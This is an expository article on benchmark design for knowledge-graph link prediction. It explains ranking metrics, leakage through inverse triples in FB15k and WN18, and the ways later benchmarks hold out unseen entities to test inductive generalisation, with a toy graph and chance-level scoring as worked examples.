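# Testing generalisation to unseen entities: benchmark design in knowledge-graph link prediction

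## Link prediction and how a test can be passed from memory

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts called triples, each made up of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, as in (Ludwig van Beethoven, profession, composer). Entities can be people, places, films or word senses, and relations are labels such as *profession* or *country*. In the graph, entities are points and triples are labelled arrows between them. Wikidata, DBpedia and the now-defunct Freebase are well-known public examples, and search engines and question-answering systems use similar graphs.

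All of these graphs have gaps. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 70% of the people in Freebase had no recorded place of birth and more than 99% had no recorded ethnicity. Link prediction is the task of inferring such missing facts from those already in the graph.

### Queries, ranks and scores

Researchers test a link-prediction model by hiding some of a graph's triples, training the model on the rest (the training graph) and checking whether it can recover the hidden ones. Each hidden triple (h, r, t) produces two queries: (h, r, ?), with the tail missing, and (?, r, t), with the head missing. The model scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer, and the evaluator ranks the entities by score and records the rank of the correct one. Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing Light Into the Dark*,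 explain why the test uses ranking. A knowledge graph lists only true facts, and a missing triple may be false or may simply not have been entered, so yes-or-no questions would have no reliable "no" answers.

Ten triples about invented people and films are enough to show how such a test works and how it can go wrong.

| Head | Relation | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | actedIn | Film1 |
| Ben | actedIn | Film1 |
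| Cleo | directed | Film1 |
| Dag | actedIn | Film2 |
| Film1 | country | Norway |
| Film2 | country | Chile |
| Ana | citizenOf | Norway |
| Ben | citizenOf | Norway |
| Cleo | citizenOf | Norway |
| Dag | citizenOf | Chile |

Some queries have several right answers. The graph holds three for (?, citizenOf, Norway): Ana, Ben and Cleo. If the hidden triple is (Cleo, citizenOf, Norway) and the model ranks the three in that order, a plain count puts Cleo third and penalises the model for placing two correct answers above her. Filtered ranking, the standard protocol, avoids this by first removing every other answer recorded as true in the training, validation or test data, so Cleo's rank becomes 1. The filtered rank of a tail t is 1 plus the number of entities e that score higher than t and for which (h, r, e) is not a recorded fact. The filter only removes recorded answers, so if Ana also held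 Chilean citizenship but the graph lacked that triple, a model that ranked her above Dag for (?, citizenOf, Chile) would still be penalised.

Two numbers usually summarise the ranks. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank over all queries, and Hits@k is the share of queries for which the right answer lands in the top k. Take (Cleo, citizenOf, Norway) and (Dag, citizenOf, Chile) as the hidden triples, and suppose that the filtered ranks on the four resulting queries are 1, 1, 2 and 4. Then

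MRR = (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 4 ≈ 0.69,

Hits@1 is 2/4 = 0.5 and Hits@3 is 3/4 = 0.75. Without the filter, Cleo would rank 3 instead of 1, and the MRR would drop to 0.52.

MRR and Hits@1 can rank the same models differently. A model with ranks 2, 2, 2, 2 has an MRR of 0.5 and a Hits@1 of zero, while one with ranks 1, 10, 10, 10 has an MRR of 0.33 and a Hits@1 of 0.25. Gul and Bhat (2026), in *When Metrics Disagree*, report that such conflicts are common across the standard benchmarks, which is a good reason to publish both measures. Results also depend on how the evaluator handles ties. If it gives the right answer the best position among all entities with the same score, a model that scores every entity the same gets perfect marks, as Rossi and colleagues point out. A milder form of this occurred with a published model called SimplE. When Ali and colleagues re-ran it on two common benchmarks,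 its results were close to 0% with a neutral treatment of ties and far higher with the generous one.

### Familiar entities and new ones

In the traditional design, called transductive, every entity in the test also occurs in training. On the toy graph, we would train the model on nine triples and hide the tenth, (Dag, citizenOf, Chile). Dag, Chile and Film2 would all still appear in the training graph.

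In a semi-inductive test, new entities attach to the graph the model trained on. Here the designer would remove both of Dag's triples and train the model on the remaining eight. At test time the model is given one fact about Dag, (Dag, actedIn, Film2), and the query (Dag, citizenOf, ?). Facts supplied about a new entity are called context facts, and a test that supplies k of them is a k-shot test.

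In a fully inductive test, the model trains on one graph and answers queries about a separate one, whose entities are all new. The toy graph splits into two such parts. A model can train on the seven triples about Film1, Norway and the people connected to them. Two more triples, (Dag, actedIn, Film2) and (Film2, country, Chile), form the inference graph, which is the set of triples the model may use at test time. The inference graph excludes the test triple, (Dag, citizenOf, Chile). Because the inference graph has only three entities, even a random ordering would score well, and this problem gets worse as graphs get smaller.

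Papers use these names inconsistently. Hubert, Monnin and Paulheim (2023), in *Beyond Transduction*, reviewed 129 papers on settings of this kind and found conflicting definitions under the same labels. Usage still varies. *QORH* (2026) uses "entity-inductive" for tests with new entities and familiar relations, and "fully inductive" for tests in which some or all of the relations are new as well. In the broader sense, a test is fully inductive whenever its graph contains only new entities, so whether the relations are also new has to be stated separately.

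The distinction matters because of how most link-prediction models work. According to Rossi and colleagues, the vast majority of models in 2020 were embedding models, which keep a table with one row per entity. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. In a model called TransE, for example, each relation is a vector too, and training pushes the head's vector plus the relation's vector towards the tail's vector for each true triple. Suppose training leaves Ana at (0, 1), the relation citizenOf at (2, 0) and Norway at (2, 1). To answer (Ana, citizenOf, ?), the model adds the vectors for Ana and citizenOf, gets (2, 1) and ranks Norway first.

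If we replace Ana with someone who was not in training, the calculation fails at its first step because there is no row to look up. The programmer can add a row of random numbers, but then the sum lands at a random point and the ranking is random too, however well the model did on familiar entities. *THOR* (2026), which deals with graphs whose facts carry extra qualifiers, reports a direct test in which three transductive models scored very low on unseen entities.

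### Three routes to Chile

Even on a transductive test, a model can reach the right answer in different ways. It might use any of three methods to answer the query (Dag, citizenOf, ?), whose answer is Chile.

A model can predict the triple (Dag, citizenOf, Chile) by recall, reproducing it because the triple or a trivial rewording of it was in the training data. For a pretrained language model, the training data includes all its pretraining text, so recall is possible even when the benchmark's training graph omits the fact.

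Another is a statistical regularity that does not depend on whom the query is about. Apart from Dag's triple, every citizenOf fact in the graph ends in Norway, so a model that always ranks Norway first is right about Ana, Ben and Cleo and wrong about Dag. It scores a Hits@1 of 0.75 over the four citizenOf queries without using any facts about the people.

The remaining way to answer is to infer from facts about the entity. Dag acted in Film2, and Film2's country is Chile. Ana and Ben both acted in a film whose country is also their country of citizenship, so the graph supports the rule that if x acted in f, and f has country c, then x is a citizen of c. Applied to Dag, the rule gives Chile. The rule can fail, since actors do work abroad, and it is also learned from frequencies. But unlike the habit of answering "Norway", its output depends on the evidence about Dag. If Dag had acted in Film1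 instead of Film2, the rule would give Norway, while a model that relies on the frequency of answers would give the same list as before.

Real graphs offer both kinds. In *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (2015), Toutanova and Chen use Barack Obama's nationality as their example of inference. He was born in Honolulu, which is a city in the United States, so his nationality is American. They also note that a model can learn that the United States is a common nationality in Freebase. Both routes lead to the same answer for Obama, so the score doesn't show which one the model used. Dag is a more useful test case because the two routes lead to different answers.

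### Reverse triples in FB15k and WN18

FB15k and WN18, the two datasets on which the field measured its early progress, are the clearest example of a test that models can pass by recall instead of inference. Antoine Bordes and colleagues released both in 2013. FB15k is a sample of Freebase with 14,951 entities and 592,213 triples, which they divided at random into training, validation and test sets. WN18 comes from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between their meanings.

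A random split does no harm when every triple is a separate fact, but Freebase stored many facts twice. For example, one triple links the film *A Room with a View* to James Ivory by the relation *directed_by*, and another links Ivory to the film by the inverse relation. WordNet does the same with pairs such as *has_part* and *part_of*. A random split often puts one triple from such a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. On the toy graph, this would be like training on (Chile, hasCitizen, Dag) and testing on (Dag, citizenOf, Chile), where a model only has to learn that hasCitizen is the inverse of citizenOf. A dataset has leakage when its training data contains a test answer or a trivial restatement of one.

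Estimates of the leakage in FB15k depend on what is counted. Toutanova and Chen counted the test triples whose two entities were already linked in training by any other relation, in either direction, and got 80.9% for FB15k and 94.0% for WN18. In *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020) counted only the test triples whose exact reverse was in the training set. Using Freebase's own list of reverse relations, they found 41,529 of 59,071 in FB15k, or 70.3%. For WN18 they found 4,658 of 5,000. The FB15k triples that appear only in the first count have some other link in training. That link may be a near-duplicate, such as a footballer's position over a career and the same footballer's position on a team roster, or a relation that is only correlated with the missing one, as living in a city is with working there. A correlated relation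 is fair evidence. Later papers often quote the 81% as the share of test triples with an inverse in training, which somewhat overstates the inverse problem.

Akrami and colleagues wrote a rule-based program that finds pairs of relations whose entity pairs overlap by more than 80% and answers a query by looking up the matching triple. It uses no embeddings and learns nothing about individual entities. Its Hits@1 was 71.6% on FB15k, where the best embedding model had 73.8%, and 96.4% on WN18, where the best embedding model had 94.6%. A model could therefore roughly match the state of the art of the time on either dataset by learning which relations link the same entities. Akrami and colleagues also make the more basic objection that the matching triples enter the database together, so nobody in practice needs to predict one from the other.

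Toutanova and Chen had already built a replacement for FB15k. They took its 401 most frequent relations, compared the entity pairs of each relation with those of every other (in both directions), and kept only one relation wherever at least 97% of the pairs matched. This left 237 relations, which gave FB15k-237 its name. They then removed every validation and test triple whose two entities were directly linked in training, though they acknowledged that such links could be legitimate in a realistic setting. The MRR of a simple model that relied only on direct links fell from 0.78 on FB15k to 0.06 on the new dataset.

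Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017) suggested in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* that the older datasets were still in use because nobody had measured how serious the problem was. They wrote their own inverse-relation rule, ran it on the common benchmarks alongside their neural model ConvE, and made WN18RR, a version of WN18 with the inverse relations removed. The last two columns below come from their experiments.

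| Dataset | Entities | Relations | Test triples | Inverse rule, Hits@1 | ConvE, Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 14,951 | 1,345 | 59,071 | 65.8% | 55.8% |
| WN18 | 40,943 | 18 | 5,000 | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 237 | 20,466 | 0.7% | 23.7% |
| WN18RR | 40,943 | 11 | 3,134 | 35% | 40% |

In the bottom row, the rule still gets 35% on WN18RR, not far behind the neural network, because some WordNet relations are their own inverse. If one word is *similar to* another, the second is also similar to the first. Deleting one relation from each inverse pair doesn't remove such relations, so a training triple (a, similar_to, b) still reveals the answer to the test triple (b, similar_to, a). FB15k-237 avoids this problem because it also removes from the test set every pair of entities directly linked in the training set.

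An audit can miss a leak that its rule isn't designed to catch. Dettmers and colleagues recommended a third dataset, YAGO3-10, partly because their inverse rule scored close to zero on it. Akrami and colleagues later found that two of its relations, *isAffiliatedTo* and *playsFor*, are near-duplicates with subject and object in the same order, and that 2,561 of the dataset's 5,000 test triples had a duplicate in training. Their overlap rule, which catches duplicates as well as inverses, reached 51.6% Hits@1 on YAGO3-10 and beat the embedding models.

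Akrami and colleagues thought the leak had also misled researchers about which methods were better. On FB15k a model named ComplEx beat the older TransE on Hits@10 by 83.2% to 62.4%, but on FB15k-237 it lost by 42.3% to 47.5%. That reversal looks less solid in the comparison that Rossi and colleagues published the same year, with different implementations and settings. There ComplEx stayed ahead on both datasets, by 90.5% to 84.7% and by 53.0% to 49.7%. In both studies, scores fell steeply for nearly every model once the reverse triples were removed. The exceptions were two of the sixteen embedding models that Rossi and colleagues tested, which scored slightly higher on FB15k-237 than on FB15k, where both had done badly. FB15k and WN18 are still sometimes used. For example, *Graph Collaborative Attention Network for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports results on them beside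 their replacements.

### The 212 strangers in WN18RR

WN18RR also has a second flaw, which is that some of its test entities never occur in training. A user pointed this out in the GitHub thread *About WN18RR*, and the dataset's maintainer checked and found 212 of them. Because other papers had already used the dataset, the maintainer left it unchanged and advised people to treat the triples containing these entities like any others. A model would probably give those triples random ranks, and scores would remain comparable as long as everyone did the same.

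AmpliGraph, a software library for knowledge-graph embedding models, reports 209 unseen entities across 210 test triples in WN18RR and has an option to drop those triples. They make up about 6.7% of the test set, so a model that stores one vector per entity cannot score much above 93% on the full set. Dropping them would also raise ConvE's Hits@1 from 40% to about 43%, if it got none of them right.

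WN18RR does not test generalisation to new entities, even though 209 entities in its test set happen to be absent from training. These entities are spread over 210 test triples, so nearly every one occurs only in the triple the model has to complete. With no other facts about the entity, even a perfect reasoner could not infer the answer. A test on new entities has to keep them out of training and also supply some information about them, whether triples or text.

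### What cleaning leaves in place

FB15k-237 and WN18RR repaired the facts in a test. Apart from strays like these, the entities stayed the same, and each still had a trained vector. Suppose two models train on nine of the ten toy triples, with no reverse relations, and both correctly answer (Dag, citizenOf, ?) with Chile, scoring a Hits@1 of 1. One applies the rule about actors and film countries. The other uses a vector for Dag, which training on (Dag, actedIn, Film2) moved to a position from which citizenOf leads to Chile. Now suppose Dag is left out of training and appears only at test time, with the same fact about Film2. The first model still answers Chile, but the second has no vector for Dag and cannot answer. Cleaning the facts would not have revealed this difference while Dag was in the training graph.

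Cleaning also does little to remove regularities that a model can exploit. On FB15k-237, Toutanova and Chen ran a baseline that used only how often each entity fills each slot of a relation, with no information linking the two ends of a query. Its MRR was 0.235, against 0.266 for their best embedding model. A model could therefore get a large part of the 2015 score while ignoring the entity in the query, although better-tuned embedding models later reached about 0.35, well above what frequency alone achieved. Some individual relations are easier still, such as one in FB15k-237 that pairs travel destinations with the months for which it records their climate. Akrami and colleagues found that TransE reached an MRR of 0.98 on this relation, because every destination is paired with every month.

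The reverse mistake, assuming that holding entities out removes leaked facts, is just as easy to make. Several of the standard inductive tests are cut from FB15k-237 and WN18RR, and *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (2026) still evaluates on twelve that draw on these two graphs and a third, NELL-995. Any leaks that survived the cleaning of these graphs can pass into the tests. For example, if the context includes the fact that a new word is similar to *b*, and the test hides the triple stating that *b* is similar to the new word, the answer can be read from the context even though the word is new.

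## How entities are held out of training

To keep an entity out of training, a benchmark designer has to delete every triple that mentions it, and each deletion also removes a fact about the entity at the other end. Hiding Dag removes two of the toy graph's ten triples. Hiding Norway removes four, and Ana, Ben and Cleo lose their only recorded citizenship. The designer therefore has to choose which entities to hide and what to do with the triples that connect them to the rest of the graph. Both choices affect how hard the test is and how closely it resembles the arrival of a new entity.

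### Starting from test triples

In *Knowledge Transfer for Out-of-Knowledge-Base Entities*, Hamaguchi, Oiwa and colleagues (2017) built an early semi-inductive test from WordNet11, a sample of WordNet with 38,696 entities and 11 relations. The dataset already had a training file and a test file. Their models had to label triples as true or false, and half of the test triples were false.

1. Take N triples from the test file and mark their heads, their tails or both as candidates.
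2. Keep a candidate as an unseen entity if at least one training triple links it to an entity that is not a candidate.
3. Sort the training file. Triples without unseen entities form the new training graph, and triples with exactly one become context facts for test time. Discard triples with two.
4. Discard any of the N test triples that contain no unseen entity.

The procedure produces a training graph, a set of context facts and a test set. Hamaguchi and colleagues ran it with three values of N (1,000, 3,000 and 5,000) and all three ways of marking candidates, which gave nine datasets.

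Suppose the toy graph's test file holds only (Dag, citizenOf, Chile) and its training file holds the other nine triples. If we mark heads, the procedure yields the semi-inductive test on Dag described earlier. If we mark tails, the unseen entity is Chile, and the test imitates a film database that has no earlier record of the country. If we mark both, Dag and Chile both qualify, since each has a link to Film2, and those two links become context facts. They were Film2's only links, so Film2 no longer occurs in the training graph. An embedding model therefore has no vector for Film2 and can't use either context fact. The procedure, as Hamaguchi and colleagues describe it, does not check for such cases.

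Picking triples first also favours well-connected entities, because an entity with many triples is more likely to appear in the test file. With N = 1,000 and tails marked, the 942 unseen entities came with 15,277 context facts, or about 16 each, while the average WordNet11 entity occurs in about six training triples. This reverses the usual pattern, in which new entities have fewer facts than established ones.

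The training graph shrinks quickly as N grows. The largest dataset (N = 5,000, both ends marked) hides 4,963 entities, which cuts the training graph from 112,581 triples to 57,601. The unseen entities bring 48,425 context facts, equal to 84% of the remaining training graph. Kochsiek and Gemulla (2023), in *A Benchmark for Semi-Inductive Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*, object that with this kind of sampling the context may even outgrow the training graph. Hardly any real graph takes in that much at once. The best model's accuracy fell from 87.3% on the mildest dataset (N = 1,000, heads marked) to 68.2% on this one, where guessing would score about 50%. A score on such a test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the graph the designer removed.

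### Starting from entities

Albooyeh, Goel and Kazemi (2020), in *Out-of-Sample Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, sampled entities instead of triples. Their input was FB15k-237 or WN18RR.

1. Merge the training, validation and test triples into one graph.
2. Among the entities that occur in at least two triples, pick 20% at random as unseen.
3. Delete triples that link two unseen entities. Set aside triples with one unseen entity for evaluation, and train on the rest.
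4. Delete any other entity or relation that no longer occurs in the training graph, along with its triples.
5. Drop unseen entities that have fewer than two triples left.
6. Assign half of the unseen entities to validation and half to the test.

The resulting datasets are called oFB15k-237 and oWN18RR. At test time, each triple of an unseen entity is hidden in turn while the model is given the others. Each unseen entity therefore needs at least two triples, which nearly all of the entities accidentally missing from WN18RR's training set would lack.

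All eight entities of the toy graph occur in at least two triples, and 20% of eight rounds to two. If Ben and Dag are drawn, the six triples left for training still include every relation. Ben can be used for validation and Dag for testing. Ana is now the only actor in training whose citizenship matches her film's country, but a model could still learn the rule from her and apply it to Dag.

If Dag and Norway are drawn, the test set ends up empty. Holding out Norway removes three of the four citizenOf triples from training, and holding out Dag removes the fourth, so step 4 deletes the relation. Dag and Norway then have one triple each, so step 5 drops them both.

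On a full-sized graph, an unlucky draw can't leave the test set empty, but holding out entities still removes a considerable share of the triples from training. FB15k-237 has 310,116 triples, and the training graph of oFB15k-237 keeps 193,490 of them, or 62%. Uniform sampling gives every entity with at least two triples the same one-in-five chance of being "new", whether it is an obscure film or the United States. The unseen test entities in oFB15k-237 have about 39 triples each on average, which is a lot for a new entity. In oWN18RR, a much sparser graph, the average is about four.

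Albooyeh and colleagues found that a model does better on unseen entities if its training simulates them. For half of the training triples, they treated one of the two entities as new and computed its vector from its neighbours instead of looking it up. This raised one model's MRR from 0.305 to 0.390 on oWN18RR, but only from 0.246 to 0.256 on oFB15k-237.

Daza, Cochez and Groth (2020), in *Inductive Entity Representations from Text via Link Prediction*, used a similar split. According to Kochsiek and Gemulla, they also merged existing datasets and sampled unseen entities uniformly. However, their model receives a text description of each unseen entity instead of a set of triples. Galkin, Berrendorf and Hoyt (2022), in *An Open Challenge for Inductive Link Prediction on Knowledge Graphs*, point out that a test without an inference graph mainly measures how well the model encodes text.

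### Hiding only little-known entities

Kochsiek and Gemulla argue that popular entities make poor test cases for two reasons. First, they are unlikely to be missing from a graph when a model trains on it. The best-connected entities in a graph like Wikidata are either types, such as *human* and *organization*, or famous names, such as Germany and Albert Einstein. Second, removing them distorts the graph. Hiding *human*, for example, would remove a basic fact about every person in Wikidata.

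The Wikidata5M-SI benchmark has four design goals. Unseen entities should come from the long tail, the number of facts supplied about them should vary, the amount of text should vary too, and the graph should be too large for the model to be retrained whenever a new entity arrives. The benchmark is built from Wikidata5M, a graph of Wikidata's five million most common entities.

1. Consider only entities that occur in 11 to 20 triples.
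2. Sample 500 of them for validation and 500 for the test, stratified by degree so that each degree from 11 to 20 has its share.
3. Remove all 1,000 entities and all their facts from the training graph.
4. Keep 11 facts about each unseen entity, giving 5,500 triples per split. Each triple takes a turn as the query, and up to ten others can serve as context.

The Wikidata5M-SI training graph still has 20,600,187 triples about 4,593,103 entities. The 1,000 hidden entities had at most 20 facts each, so hiding them removed at most 20,000 triples, or about 0.1% of the graph, compared with 38% in oFB15k-237. A model trained on Wikidata5M-SI therefore learns from almost the same graph as it would in practice.

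The upper limit of 20 facts excludes popular entities, and the lower limit of 11 guarantees enough facts for the ten-shot task. The lower limit is less realistic, since a new entity may well have only one fact or none. Kochsiek and Gemulla address this by withholding some of each entity's facts in the tasks with fewer shots.

A bigger difficulty is that little-known entities are not necessarily new. People make up 61% of the entities with 11 to 20 triples, against 39% of all entities, which seems about right for a graph that keeps gaining people. But French communes make up another 7%, against 1% of all entities, and most of them have existed for centuries but have few recorded facts. Degree is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for novelty when a graph has no dates.

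The original validation and test splits of Wikidata5M were meant to be transductive, but they contain some entities that never occur in training. Kochsiek and Gemulla removed every triple that contained such an entity, which left 4,983 validation and 4,977 test triples. WN18RR still has the same flaw.

### Cutting out two separate graphs

In all of these tests, the unseen entities attach to familiar ones. *Inductive Relation Prediction by Subgraph Reasoning* (Teru, Denis and Hamilton, 2020) uses a test with no familiar entities, made by cutting two separate graphs out of one existing dataset. The paper uses this test to evaluate GraIL, a model that scores a possible triple from the paths between its two entities and stores no vectors for individual entities.

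1. Pick several entities at random as roots.
2. Collect the neighbours of each root up to a fixed number of hops away, with a cap on how many new entities can join at each hop.
3. Combine these neighbourhoods into the training graph.
4. Remove the training graph from the original, and repeat steps 1 to 3 on what is left to make the inference graph.
5. Hide 10% of the triples in the inference graph as the test set.

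*Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion* (Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang, 2024) gives the usual settings as two hops and at most 50 entities per hop. Under these settings, a root with 30 direct neighbours and another 120 two hops away would add 30 + 50 = 80 entities.

If the first root on the toy graph is Ana, the first hop reaches Film1 and Norway, and the second reaches Ben and Cleo. Dag, Film2 and Chile are left for the inference graph, the same division as before. No triples have to be deleted, because the toy graph was already in two pieces. If Cleo had also directed Film2, Film2 would be three hops from Ana and would still stay out of the training graph, but the triple (Cleo, directed, Film2) would have one end in each graph, and the designer would have to delete it. Real graphs have many such triples, and deleting them changes the distances between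 the remaining entities, sometimes enough to reveal the answers. Shomer and colleagues therefore propose graph partitioning, which aims to split the graph where few triples cross.

Teru and colleagues made twelve datasets this way, four each from WN18RR, FB15k-237 and NELL-995. They are small. The first WN18RR version has 2,746 training entities, 922 inference entities and 188 test triples. The four versions are supposed to grow, but the WN18RR training graph shrinks from 12,078 entities in the third version to 3,861 in the fourth, while the inference graph grows to 7,084.

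The unseen entities form whole neighbourhoods, including their well-connected members. The designer extracts the training graph first and takes the inference graph from what remains. A well-connected entity lies within two hops of many possible roots, so it has a good chance of ending up in the training graph. Shomer and colleagues varied the settings on FB15k-237 and found that more triples in one graph left fewer for the other. With 10 training roots, the training graph had 91,843 triples and the inference graph had 18,370. With 40 training roots, the numbers were 210,109 and 973.

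Lee, Chung and Whang's *InGram* (2023) extends the test to new relations. According to Shomer and colleagues, its datasets are built by the same procedure, with 10 roots for the training graph and 20 for the inference graph, but the inference graph may also contain relations that never occur in training. The suffixes 25, 50, 75 and 100 show how much of the inference graph uses new relations. FB-25 has 163 relations in its training graph and 216 in its inference graph, so at least 53 are new. In FB-100, all the relations in the inference graph are new. This kind of test imitates moving a model to a database with a different schema.

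Most models built for new entities still assume that relations were seen in training. On NL-100, one of the datasets with only new relations, GraIL had an MRR of 0.135, while InGram had 0.309. InGram infers what a relation does from how it occurs alongside others, which requires a large enough inference graph. If we trained on the toy graph without any citizenOf triples and then asked about Dag's citizenship, the three-entity inference graph would contain no other example of the relation for the model to infer its role from.

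Galkin and colleagues used a simpler method for ILPC 2022, an open competition. They merged the splits of CoDEx, a dataset drawn from Wikidata, sampled some of its entities for the inference graph and left the rest for training. They then kept only the triples whose two entities were in the same group, deleted inference triples with relations absent from training, and removed disconnected entities. The smaller dataset, ILPC22-S, has 10,230 training entities and 6,653 inference entities. The larger one, ILPC22-L, has 46,626 training entities and 29,246 inference entities. It has 202,446 training triples, more than seven times as many as the largest GraIL dataset.

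The price is easy to work out. If a share p of the entities goes to the inference graph at random, a triple survives only if both of its ends land on the same side, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

In ILPC22-S, p is about 0.39, so we would expect 52% of the triples to survive, which is close to the actual proportion. ILPC22-S has nearly as many entities as the medium-sized version of CoDEx, presumably its source (16,883 against 17,050), but only 53% as many triples (108,280 against 206,205). The missing triples are the ones that linked the two groups. In the toy graph, moving Cleo, Film2 and Norway to the inference side would leave four of the ten triples, and no film would still be linked to a country.

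Sampling entities this way treats a country, a type and a minor actor alike. Germany, for example, can be in the training graph or the inference graph, but not both.

### Letting the calendar decide

When a knowledge graph records when each fact happened, a benchmark designer doesn't have to choose the new entities. *Inductive Reasoning for Temporal Knowledge Graphs with Emerging Entities* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses four such event graphs. Three come from ICEWS, a system for early warning of political crises, and the fourth comes from GDELT, a database of world events. A typical fact is that a Nigerian judge investigated a certain person on a certain day.

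Zhao and colleagues split temporal knowledge graphs chronologically, training on the first 50% of the timeline, validating on the next 20% and testing on the last 30%. Studies of these graphs usually split them 8:1:1, but Zhao and colleagues chose a longer test period because it includes more unseen entities. They define an emerging entity at time t as one that occurs in some fact at t and in none before it.

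They then tested the models in two settings. In the "Emerging" setting, the query concerns the moment when the entity first appears, so the model has no earlier facts about it and often has only its name. In the "Unknown" setting, the entity is also absent from training and validation, but the query comes later, and the model can use facts about the entity from earlier in the test period. Every method scored higher in the Unknown setting on all four graphs. The Emerging setting is very hard. On ICEWS14, which covers the events of 2014, the best model reached an MRR of 0.169 and the runner-up 0.135.

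Zhao and colleagues write that about 25% of entities do not occur in training, but the emerging entities they list for each dataset make up 13% to 19% of the total. The lower figures may exclude entities that first appear during the validation period.

A chronological split is more realistic than a random one. Nobody has to delete facts that cross a boundary, the training graph is what a real system would have had on that date, and countries and major institutions usually appear early in the data, so they rarely count as new. However, an entity that counts as new may be new only to the dataset. Zhao and colleagues discuss the entity "Presidential Candidate (Mexico)", a role that had existed for generations before anyone began recording these events. The approach also needs dated facts, which FB15k-237 and WN18RR lack. If the model includes a pretrained language model, the date that matters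 is the cutoff of its training text, which may be years after the event.

### Which data a developer may tune on

Developers use validation data to choose settings such as the learning rate and to decide when to stop training. On a transductive benchmark, the validation triples are another random sample. On a benchmark with unseen entities, keeping the test graph hidden conflicts with validating on data that resembles it.

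| Benchmark | Source of the validation triples | Test graph stays hidden? | Validation entities are new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet11 splits (2017) | Training entities | Yes | No |
| oFB15k-237, oWN18RR | A separate set of unseen entities | Yes | Yes |
| Wikidata5M-SI | 500 other unseen entities | Yes | Yes |
| GraIL's datasets | The training graph | Yes | No |
| FB-25 to FB-100 | The test's inference graph | No | Yes |
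| ILPC 2022 | The test's inference graph | No | Yes |
| Event graphs, 5:2:3 | The period before the test | Yes | Some |

Shomer and colleagues insist that validation triples must come from the training graph, because nobody should observe the inference graph before the test. This prevents developers from tuning a model to the particular graph it will be tested on. But they then pick the version of the model that does best on familiar entities, which may not be the one that does best on new ones. Hamaguchi and colleagues had a more severe version of this problem, because they used validation data with no new entities to set the score above which a triple counts as true.

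Galkin and colleagues took the validation triples for ILPC 2022 from the inference graph, so competitors can tune a model on the same entities that appear in the test. They withheld a third set of triples to rank the final submissions. Competitors cannot tune on these triples, but the triples come from the same inference graph, so their entities are not new to competitors who have tuned on that graph.

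The semi-inductive benchmarks that set aside separate unseen entities for validation avoid both problems. A designer of a fully inductive benchmark could do the same by cutting a third graph, but this would mean deleting even more triples.

Pretraining can expose the test graph too. The developers of ULTRA, a knowledge-graph foundation model, pretrained it on several graphs, including FB15k-237, WN18RR and CoDEx, so that it could answer queries about others without retraining. Most fully inductive tests are taken from these three graphs, so a triple hidden in the inference graph may have been in ULTRA's training data. For each of their tests, Shomer and colleagues retrained ULTRA without the graph the test came from. The largest effect was on one of the CoDEx tests, where Hits@10 dropped from 50.4% to 45.7%. On several others it hardly changed. ULTRA stores no vectors for individual entities,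 which probably limits how much it can gain from having trained on them, but an entity is unseen only if it is absent from all of the model's training data.

### Whether everything in the test should be new

Benchmark designers disagree about whether the training and test entities should be completely disjoint. The argument for it is that a model cannot then rely on memorised entities. In the semi-inductive test on Dag, the model still has trained vectors for Chile and Norway, so some of its score may reflect what it stored about the candidates instead of what it inferred about Dag. If Chile and Film2 are new as well, the model has no stored entity vectors to use and has to rely on patterns among the relations. Teru and colleagues describe an entirely new graph as the extreme case of the inductive setting. They also point out that the method of Hamaguchi and colleagues cannot handle it, because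 that method builds a new entity's vector from its neighbours' trained vectors.

The case against disjoint tests is that new entities usually join a graph that already exists. Teru and colleagues themselves motivate their work with new users and products on shopping sites and new molecules in biomedical graphs, all of which do so. Hamaguchi and colleagues use the example of the film *Blade Runner* being added to a database that already lists the novel it was based on and records the novel as science fiction. We can infer that the film is probably science fiction too. A disjoint test cannot include this question, since the novel and the genre would both have to be new. Similarly, if a new actress called Eva appeared in Film1, we could infer that she is probably Norwegian from what the model learned about Film1 in training, but a disjoint test could not include this question because Film1 is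 already in the training graph.

Galkin and colleagues separate links between seen and unseen entities from links between two unseen ones. A disjoint test covers only links between unseen entities. This is realistic when an organisation applies a model trained on a public graph to private data, although the two graphs would probably still share countries, currencies and types. For a graph that keeps growing, links between seen and unseen entities matter at least as much, and Wikidata5M-SI matches that case more closely.

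The choice also affects which models can be tested. A model that averages the trained vectors of a new entity's neighbours cannot run on GraIL's datasets, because those neighbours have no trained vectors. On Wikidata5M-SI, a model of this type was the best of those that used only the graph, with an MRR of 0.333 when it had ten context facts. Kochsiek and Gemulla also planned to test NodePiece and NBFNet, two models that can handle entirely new graphs, but the available implementations ran out of memory on a graph of that size. Their study therefore could not show whether models that do well on disjoint graphs also do well when new entities join a large existing graph.

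## Scoring answers when graphs differ in size

How a designer splits a graph also determines how many wrong answers the correct one must outrank. For a query on the whole of FB15k-237, a model ranks 14,541 entities. The inference graphs that Teru and colleagues cut from the same data have between 1,093 and 3,051 entities, and one of their NELL-995 graphs has only 225. In many papers, the model ranks just 51 candidates whatever the size of the graph. A Hits@10 of 50% is good against 14,541 candidates but poor against 51.

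### What guessing scores

Suppose a query has n candidates, one of them correct, and a model puts them in random order. The correct answer is equally likely to land in each of the n positions, so it lands in the top k with probability k/n:

expected Hits@k = k/n (for k up to n).

Its reciprocal rank is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/n, each with probability 1/n. The average is therefore

expected reciprocal rank = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n = Hₙ/n,

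where Hₙ, the n-th harmonic number, is the sum in brackets. Hₙ grows very slowly, roughly as the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58, so the chance level falls almost in proportion to the number of candidates.

| Candidates | n | Hits@10 by guessing | MRR by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy inference graph (Dag, Film2, Chile) | 3 | 100% | 0.61 |
| The answer and 50 sampled negatives | 51 | 19.6% | 0.089 |
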